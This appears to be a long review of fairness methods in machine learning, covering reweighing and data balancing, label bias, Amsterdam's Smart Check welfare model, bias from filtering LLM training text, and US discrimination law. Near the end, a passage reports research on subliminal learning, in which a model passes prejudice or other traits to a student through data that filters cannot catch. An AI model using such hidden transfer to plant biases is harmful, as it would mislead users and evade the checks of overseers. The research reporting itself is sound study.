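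Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, ran a much larger test. They collected 44 datasets, which gave 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more protected attributes. For each combination, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and applied seven fairness methods on each of five random splits into training and test data, producing 5,440 models. They measured each model's accuracy in two ways and its fairness by the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds.

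Many of the methods changed these scores by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. When a method did reduce a gap, accuracy often fell too. No method was consistently the best, and the rankings changed with the dataset and how it was split. The prototype method tended to rank well, but it sometimes failed to reach a solution or gave everyone the same label. An organization that chose the method that ranked best on one dataset could therefore easily choose a poor one for its own data.

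The researchers then looked for dataset properties that predict a method's performance. For the gap in equalized odds, the only property that mattered for every method was how accurately the other features predict the protected attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

Of the seven methods, only the prototype method and Feldman and colleagues' method of aligning feature values change the data before training. The study left out reweighing and relabeling, so it is better evidence about fairness methods in general than about pre-processing.

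Earlier comparisons gave reasons for caution. According to Simson and colleagues, a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues is among the studies in which seemingly minor choices about preparing data considerably affected fairness. In 2021, Agrawal and colleagues found large differences between datasets. Yet researchers still rely heavily on the census income data, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, in which critics have found artificial prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes.

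### When the test labels are biased

All of these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan pointed out in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that researchers often recognize label bias when they design a fair model but forget it when they evaluate the model.

Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group pass a skills test. 80 percent of those who pass and 20 percent of those who fail would do the job well. But supervisors have wrongly rated half of the capable women as incapable in the company's records.

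| | Women who passed the test | Women who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 40 | 10 |
| Not capable | 10 | 40 |
| Recorded as capable | 20 | 5 |
| Recorded as not capable | 30 | 45 |

The best rule is to accept the women who passed. It is correct for 80 of the 100 women but agrees with the records for only 65. Rejecting every woman is correct for 50 and agrees with the records for 75. If a company switched from rejecting every woman to the best rule and measured accuracy against the records, it would seem to lose 10 percentage points of accuracy among women, when it had actually gained 30.

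Wick and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data. They created a dataset in which the label was unrelated to the protected attribute, added label bias and selection bias, and trained models on the biased version. Models trained with a fairness method could be more accurate on data without the added bias than models trained without one. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and thought it a serious limitation that the paper's own method assumes its unlabeled data are fair.

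A drop in measured accuracy doesn't show that a repair is right, either. If the supervisors' ratings had been correct, accepting the women who passed would have lowered actual accuracy too. To find out whether the ratings were correct, the company needs better labels for at least some people, such as scores from a work trial graded by someone who doesn't know the applicant's sex.

### When a fairness rule recovers the accurate model

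Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training a model to satisfy equal opportunity, as measured on the biased data, can sometimes produce the accurate model without better labels. They considered training data in which qualified members of a disadvantaged group are missing, wrongly labeled as unqualified, or both. A model trained on such data in the ordinary way may reject the whole group.

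In the hiring example, 20 of the 25 women recorded as capable passed the test, as did 120 of the 150 capable men, so the pass rate was 80 percent in both groups. Accepting everyone who passed therefore satisfies equal opportunity even in the biased records, because the supervisors' mistakes removed the same fraction of capable women from those who passed and those who failed. To satisfy equal opportunity, a model that rejected every woman would also have to reject every man, which would raise the number of mistakes about men from 60 to 150. Accepting everyone who passed is the best rule, and training selects it because it differs from the records for 95 people, while rejecting everyone differs for 175.

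Blum and Stangl found that training a model to satisfy equal opportunity can recover the best rule even from severely biased data. This holds if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Any number of the group's records can then be missing or mislabeled, as long as some correct ones remain.

The proof needs several assumptions:

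- The two groups have the same true base rate, and the best rule for each group accepts the same share of people and makes the same share of mistakes.
- Those mistakes are spread evenly, and so is the bias. If supervisors had mainly underrated the women who passed the test, the best rule would no longer satisfy equal opportunity in the records.
- The model may use a different rule for each group.
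- There is unlimited data.

Equalized odds would fail in the hiring example. Of the people recorded as not capable, 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men passed the test, so this definition excludes the best rule. Demographic parity fails when qualified members of a group are missing from the records, because the remaining members pass less often. Blum and Stangl say that it also fails when people are only mislabeled, but that seems too strong. In the hiring example, half of the men and half of the women passed, so demographic parity permits the best rule, and training would select it.

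They also examined a version of reweighing that raises the disadvantaged group's base rate to match the other group's. In the example, every woman recorded as capable would count three times. The women who passed would then have 60 weighted records labeled "capable" and 30 labeled "not capable", so the model would accept them. But it would estimate their chance of being capable at 67 percent instead of the correct 80 percent. If the capable women had been missing rather than mislabeled, counting the remaining ones twice would have restored the correct figure.

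This explains an apparent disagreement with *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that reweighing can correct selection bias but not label bias. Favier and colleagues wanted to recover the true probabilities, whereas Blum and Stangl needed only the right yes-or-no decisions. The difference may not matter to an employer that uses a single cut-off near 50 percent, but it will matter to one that ranks applicants by score.

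Reweighing can fail completely when records are both missing and mislabeled. Suppose a quarter of men and a quarter of women are capable, and the test identifies them perfectly. Of 120 women, 30 are capable, but supervisors mislabel 15 of them as not capable. Two-thirds of the other 90 women are missing from the records. The company then has records for 60 women and lists 15 of them, or 25 percent, as capable. The figure for men is the same, so reweighing changes nothing. But half of the women who passed the test are mislabeled, so a model trained on these records appears equally accurate whether it accepts or rejects women who pass. Requiring the model to satisfy equal opportunity still produces the best rule.

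*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model is fair and robust and that the bias meets certain conditions. An employer can't check from biased records whether the most accurate model is fair. Favier and colleagues make such assumptions explicit by first choosing a "fair world", such as one where both groups have the same base rate or one where people with the same features have the same chances regardless of group. The best repair depends on that choice and on how the bias arose. If the chosen world is wrong, a fairness rule can move the model away from the truth.

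### Balanced data and gender in photographs

Even correct labels in equal proportions may not be enough to make a model fair. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied models that recognize objects or activities in photographs of people. In one of its two datasets, imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men. In earlier work, models trained on such data predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Researchers call this bias amplification, because the association is stronger in the predictions than in the data.

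Wang and colleagues measured amplification by training a second program to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. The program didn't see the photograph, only the labels people had given it, such as "plate" or "fork". They called its success rate leakage, with 50 percent meaning pure guesswork. They then measured how well a program could guess from the recognition model's output. Because the model makes mistakes, they first added random errors to the human labels until these were only as accurate as the model. Amplification is the difference:

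amplification = leakage from the model − leakage from equally accurate labels

To balance the data, they removed photographs until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women.

| | Objects (COCO), original | Objects, balanced | Activities (imSitu), original | Activities, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs for training | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Leakage from the model | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
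| Leakage from equally accurate labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 score (accuracy, out of 100) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but amplification didn't fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labeled. For example, children may often appear in photographs of cooking, and they appear more often with women than with men. A model that treats a child as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training photographs. The dataset's owner can't balance children, or anything else in the photographs, against gender without labeling them first.

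The balanced object model leaked less overall, 63 percent instead of 70, so balancing had some benefit. The measure may also overstate amplification, because the second program received numerical scores from the recognition model but only yes-or-no labels from humans. Scores can reveal more about a photograph than yes-or-no labels do, even if the model amplifies nothing.

Changing the training worked better than changing the data. The researchers trained the recognition model to defeat an adversary that predicted gender from its internal features. On the original data, this cut amplification to 4.6 points for objects and 6.6 for activities, and lowered the F1 score by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. For objects, blacking out people's silhouettes still left 6.0 points of amplification, evidently because the rest of the scene contained clues to gender, and it lowered F1 by 5 points.

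### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Public agencies seldom let outsiders test their models on real decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems remain comparatively rare. Amsterdam is an exception, having given reporters the code and documents for Smart Check, a welfare-screening model that the city had repaired by reweighing. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

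Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, had been wrongly accused of fraud. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the welfare applications it investigated. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and in more than half of cases the city finds nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

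Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening from caseworkers. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a score from 0 to 1. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

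The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. City employees had decided whom to investigate and what counted as worth investigating, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal false positive share across groups, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model.

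| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row favors non-Dutch applicants and the others favor Dutch ones, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

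The city tested this model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

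The data scientists then reweighed the training data by nationality, so that investigation-worthy cases counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. This nearly equalized the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the project because it considered the system disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

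In 2023 the city tested Smart Check in a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's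 Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the city's finding, from before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Why did the bias change direction?

In the earlier tests, reweighing reduced the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, as the city intended. That was the only gap it targeted. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference was larger after reweighing. The city hadn't checked for this. Reweighing also couldn't correct past investigators' judgments about individual applications, because it left every label unchanged.

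The reversal in the pilot is harder to attribute to reweighing, because the same reweighed model had produced nearly equal shares for Western and non-Western applicants in the earlier tests. The reversal must have come from something else, such as differences in the applicants, the way investigators judged them, or chance.

The population differed from the training data. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The same score means a different probability when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56 percent chance that a case is worth investigating in data where half the cases are. If only 7 percent of real applications are worth investigating, and the features are otherwise equally informative, the same score means a chance of about 9 percent. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold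 was too low for this reason. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but the low threshold wouldn't by itself explain why the bias turned against women and Dutch applicants.

Chance could explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, or 80 of 800. A rate 22 percent higher for women would be about 98 of 800. A gap at least that large would appear about 15 percent of the time even if the model were equally likely to flag both sexes wrongly. But if the model had wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would be unlikely to arise by chance. The relative figure of 22 percent therefore isn't enough to judge how strong the evidence of bias against women was.

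The city's choice of measure also limited what reweighing could achieve. The first model's figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones in those data deserved investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent, the model would still have flagged about 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones. The city's measure is practical, though, because it requires checking only the people the model flags. To calculate false positive rates like these, the city must also find out how many of the others should have been flagged.

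Lighthouse Reports found that reweighing widened the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and says that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed. That claim goes further than the impossibility theorems, which show that the gaps can't all be closed at once, but not that several can't be narrowed together. The reporters' data also had limits. When officials reran parts of the analysis, they could not fully reproduce the city's earlier results, though the new ones were similar in substance.

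Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she points out that a model can select equal numbers of men and women in countless ways, many of which have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as Smart Check had in the pilot. This may be a coincidence, or something about these groups' applications may look suspicious to both people and models. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

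## Can bias be filtered out of the data that language and image models learn from?

Amsterdam could reweigh its data because it knew the result of each past investigation, each applicant's nationality, and the decision the model would inform. Developers of chatbots and image generators usually know none of this. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or a missing one, in text taken mostly from the web. The only label is the word the author wrote. The same model may later draft emails, answer medical questions and rank job applicants, so its training text has no base rate or false positive rate to equalize. Most web pages also don't state their author's race or sex.

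Language models learn from too much text to check by hand. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words.

### Do the definitions of fairness carry over?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no large language model (LLM) can be fair in general by any of the usual definitions.

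Unawareness fails first, because protected attributes appear throughout ordinary writing. In one example, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country", readers can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Deleting every such clue would ruin the text, and models can often guess an author's age, sex and location from the writing anyway.

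Group fairness measures have to be calculated over a specific population. A bank can compare true positive rates among its own applicants, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of applicants, and a model that treats groups equally in one region may not do so in another. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, which depends on the task, since two people may be alike as borrowers but very different as patients. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model for every task. Researchers often test it by rewriting a prompt in another dialect, but someone who had grown up in a different group might have asked a different question.

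Removing gender from the model's internal representations, as Zemel and colleagues' method does for tabular data, would have similar problems. A lender may want a model that can't tell men from women, but a doctor needs one that can. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some setting would leave little useful information.

Anthis and colleagues add that combining two fair models doesn't guarantee a fair system, which matters when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator. They also consider fairness to the people who write web pages. A search engine can give competing sites equal exposure, but when a chatbot explains how to roast coffee beans without linking to any site, none of them get exposure.

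They propose instead that developers disclose more about their training data and how people use their models, and that researchers evaluate models in specific uses, together with the people affected. Because nobody can study every use by hand, they also propose that AI systems help with the testing, although these systems may have the same blind spots as the models they test.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not a mathematical proof, and they did not measure how closely a model could approach fairness in practice. The argument is convincing against any claim that a model is fair for all purposes. But an employer that uses a chatbot to screen applicants has a known population, a decision about each applicant and eventually an outcome, so it can calculate the same rates as for any other hiring model.

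### What word embeddings showed

Developers began trying to remove bias from language software before chatbots existed. A word embedding represents each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that an embedding trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector w points along the line between "she" and "he":

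bias(w) = w · (he − she)

They then set this component to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, so "nurse" changed but "mother" did not.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that removing the gender component from word vectors mostly hid the bias. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for gender and one for how often the word appears near words about helping people. "Nurse" is (−0.5, 0.9), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.8) and "captain" is (0.5, 0.1). If the first number is set to zero for all three, "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and far from "captain".

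They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, and had a program sort the altered vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations of 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the change. A second program, trained on 1,000 words, predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy, down from 98 percent. Another method, which changed how the embedding was trained, left similar traces of the associations.

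The tests used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, and they show only that the information was still there. Whether it does harm depends on how it is used. A résumé screener could still learn to give higher scores for words that men use more often, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she".

### Who disappears when documents are filtered

The makers of C4, a large collection of English web pages, deleted every page that contained a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of the deleted documents belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual. Others dealt with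 medicine, law or politics, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

African American English was already rare in C4 before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist wasn't the main reason the dataset has so little of it. The dialect makes up 0.07 percent of the filtered documents, and the removal rates imply that it made up about 0.11 percent beforehand. The researchers identified dialects with a model trained on tweets, and that model may have missed some African American English on longer pages.

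More recent filters affect groups differently. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven of them on samples of web pages and counted mentions of people listed in Wikidata, an online database. The paper uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each of four filters removed.

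| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Quality, judged by similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, judged by similarity to selected web text | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The list of sexual words, which was meant to remove offensive content, removed nearly twice as large a share of mentions of women as of men. But it removed so few mentions that women's share of all mentions only fell from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. The last filter, which was meant to improve the quality of the text, changed the balance more, raising women's share to about 24.7 percent.

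A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One of these, the list of sexual words, had flagged 77 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. These figures leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't measure what share of all writing about transgender people the list would remove.

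Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of these sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure would probably differ for ordinary web text. Another automated system found 2,948 sentences with toxic or demeaning content that all four filters had let through.

### What happens to models trained on altered text

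Neither audit involved training a model, so they can't show whether filtering makes models less biased. Two common tests for bias in models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use pairs of sentences. In an example from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one sentence calls Italians lazy and the other calls them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. These tests measure associations, so a model could score 50 and still rank job applicants unfairly.

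Developers can also add text through counterfactual data augmentation, in which a program copies each sentence that mentions gender and swaps the gendered words. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of "the guy programmed at his computer", which becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". If 90 sentences describe male programmers and 30 describe female ones, the enlarged text has 120 of each. This resembles demographic parity, because it makes occupation independent of gender regardless of the real proportions.

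Trhlik and colleagues tested both approaches on small models that learn from about 100 million words. Training one takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an influential language model from 2018. The short training time made it practical to run controls, which showed whether an effect came from the content of the altered sentences or just from having more or less text.

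| Change to the training text | Stereotype scores | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delete toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: delete as many other sentences | Fell less | Slightly worse |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Add gender-swapped copies | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then nearly normal |
| Control: duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
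| Randomly swap references to race and gender | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

The controls make this good evidence that the content mattered. Deleting toxic sentences, which made up about 3 percent of the text, helped more than rewriting them, perhaps because the model that rewrote them introduced biases of its own. But the models tested are far too small to hold a conversation, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend checking promising methods on larger ones.

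Results from larger models are less encouraging. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that each had a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and differed only in their training text. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing text from Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but race scores in opposite directions.

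Chance could explain differences of this size. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models trained on identical text with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4.

Researchers who followed one model through training found that its bias rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little afterwards. They conclude that developers need to act during pretraining. The timing supports this, but none of the filters they compared was designed to reduce social bias, so the study doesn't show which change to the training text would work.

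Removing offensive text can also backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding text from the forum 4chan to the training data made the original model more toxic. But once researchers steered the model away from toxic language, the added text, up to a point, made it less toxic than it would otherwise have been. Seeing more toxic text seems to have helped the model represent toxicity clearly enough for researchers to suppress it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), however, reports that rewriting toxic passages before training made models much less toxic with little loss of their other abilities. Both studies measured toxicity, and a model that avoids toxic language can still assume that nurses are women.

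### Balancing photographs and captions

Image models usually learn from pictures paired with captions, and few captions mention race or sex. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people pictured in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million such pairs. The software labeled 42 percent as men and 35 percent as women. The share of people labeled Middle Eastern was about three times as high in pictures with crime-related captions as in the collection overall.

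The software found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people. When two human annotators judged race by eye, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the software. Balancing images by race therefore relies on guesses based on people's appearance.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with models trained on this or similar collections. How often men and women appeared with a word such as "sailor" explained about 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender associations. This suggests that balancing the data would help, though the researchers did not test this by training a model on balanced data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions connected these words with people who weren't white.

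Balancing a dataset can address two different problems, which Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, found that researchers often confuse. The first is that a model works worse for one group, usually because the data contains too few examples of that group. The second is that a model's predictions depend on the group, often because the data links the group to what the model predicts. Adding photographs of women may fix the first problem but not the second if most of the added women are nurses.

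At Google DeepMind, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, balanced both the number of men and women and their links with occupations. CLIP is a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Let s be 1 if a picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, let π be the share of women wanted, and let y be 1 if the picture shows a pilot. Their program gives each picture a chance q of being kept, so that on average

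q × (s − π) ≈ 0 and q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

The first condition sets the share of women in the whole collection, and the second sets the same share among pilots. If π is one half and there are 80 pictures of male pilots and 20 of female pilots, the program could keep all 20 pictures of the women and 20 of the men. In practice, it kept about 90 percent of the data.

The researchers trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion pairs. Balancing the data reduced the models' general tendency to classify a picture as showing a man, and it also weakened their links between gender and occupation. Training on balanced data for just the last tenth of the time was enough to fix the general tendency, but the links with occupations weakened only in proportion to how long the model had trained on balanced data.

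They also tried balancing objects that might act as proxies, such as briefcases. This helped with the first problem but made the second worse, probably because the program could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

At first, balancing made models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because it had removed many pictures of people. This drawback disappeared when the researchers used a newer type of model and filtered out poorly matched captions. To measure bias in the newer models, they showed each one pictures of a man and a woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table gives the largest gap between the sexes for any occupation, in percentage points, followed by two measures of quality.

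| | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, face photographs (FairFace) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gap, face photographs (UTKFace) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gap, everyday photographs (MIAP) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Objects classified correctly (ImageNet) | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct caption among the top five (COCO) | 86.0% | 87.1% |

With a gap of 30 points, the model picks one sex 65 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. That is a lot of bias to remain after balancing occupations directly, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing useful but insufficient. An earlier study of balanced photographs reached a similar conclusion about models that recognize objects and activities.

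### When groups should be treated differently

Swapping and balancing both assume that a model should connect a word equally with every group, which is sometimes false. For example, American law makes men but not women subject to a military draft, so a program that swapped the genders in a sentence about this law would add a false statement to the training text.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models recognize differences between groups, which Google's Gemini failed to do in 2024 when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The paper found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models would reward a model for ignoring group differences entirely.

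One benchmark consists of eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, or when American law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four depend on values. One question describes a man with a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair at a lawyer's office, and asks whether it would be more harmful to assume that the first man or the second had not understood the discussion. The answer counted as correct is the man in the wheelchair, because the assumption fits a stereotype.

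They used two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

When the groups differ, A counts the times the model picks the right group, B the times it picks the wrong one, and C the times it treats them alike. D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. If a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of 1,000 questions where they don't, its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of 0.

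Two of the ten models tested, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added instructions, such as to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, especially on the questions about values. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made models distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

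The experiment tested instructions given to already trained models from 2024, so it doesn't show that balancing training data has the same effect. People can also dispute the answers to the questions about values, which is why Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight sets. But the factual errors are hard to defend under any definition of fairness.

These scores may understate what models have learned about group differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because it is simpler than working out whether a difference matters. Prompting models to identify relevant differences before deciding improved their results on four benchmarks. If this explanation is right, part of the problem can be fixed without changing the training data.

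### Traits hidden in unrelated data

All these methods rely on visible signs, such as a slur, a pronoun or a woman in a photograph. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, even when the question wasn't about its favorite animal.

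*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) applies this idea to prejudice. The researchers had teacher models produce creative writing, then deleted every text that named the target group, such as Muslims. Another model then removed any text that referred even indirectly to the group. For one teacher model in the test of anti-Muslim bias, this eliminated about half of roughly 6,650 texts. If a student model trained on the remaining texts still became prejudiced, the prejudice would have to come from patterns spread across many harmless-looking texts.

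It is unclear how far this applies to pretraining. The cat experiment used text from a single model that had been given a trait on purpose, whereas text on the web has many authors. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper on subliminal learning attributes the effect to LoRA, which reduces the computation needed to adjust a finished model by training only a small number of added weights. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights, so the effect might not occur there. The risk seems greater for developers who train one model on text written by another, which is now common. They would need to test the trained model for prejudice as well as filter its data, because there may be nothing in any single text for a filter to find.

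## What does discrimination law require, and does it allow data to be adjusted by group?

An employer whose hiring records show a gap between groups can get into legal trouble whether or not it adjusts the records before training a model on them. If it leaves them as they are, the model may reject one group so often that a court finds discrimination. If it uses race or sex to change them, someone who misses out on a job as a result may sue for discrimination.

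### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and it depends on the employer's motive. In 1971 the Supreme Court recognized a second kind of discrimination, disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disqualified Black workers more often than white workers. The court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

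In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel divides a disparate impact case into three steps. Workers must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

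In the invented hiring round, the model accepted 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a gap that would probably be enough for the first step. The employer could answer that 80 percent of the people it accepted from each group were qualified. The applicants would then have to find a method that works equally well and accepts more people from group B.

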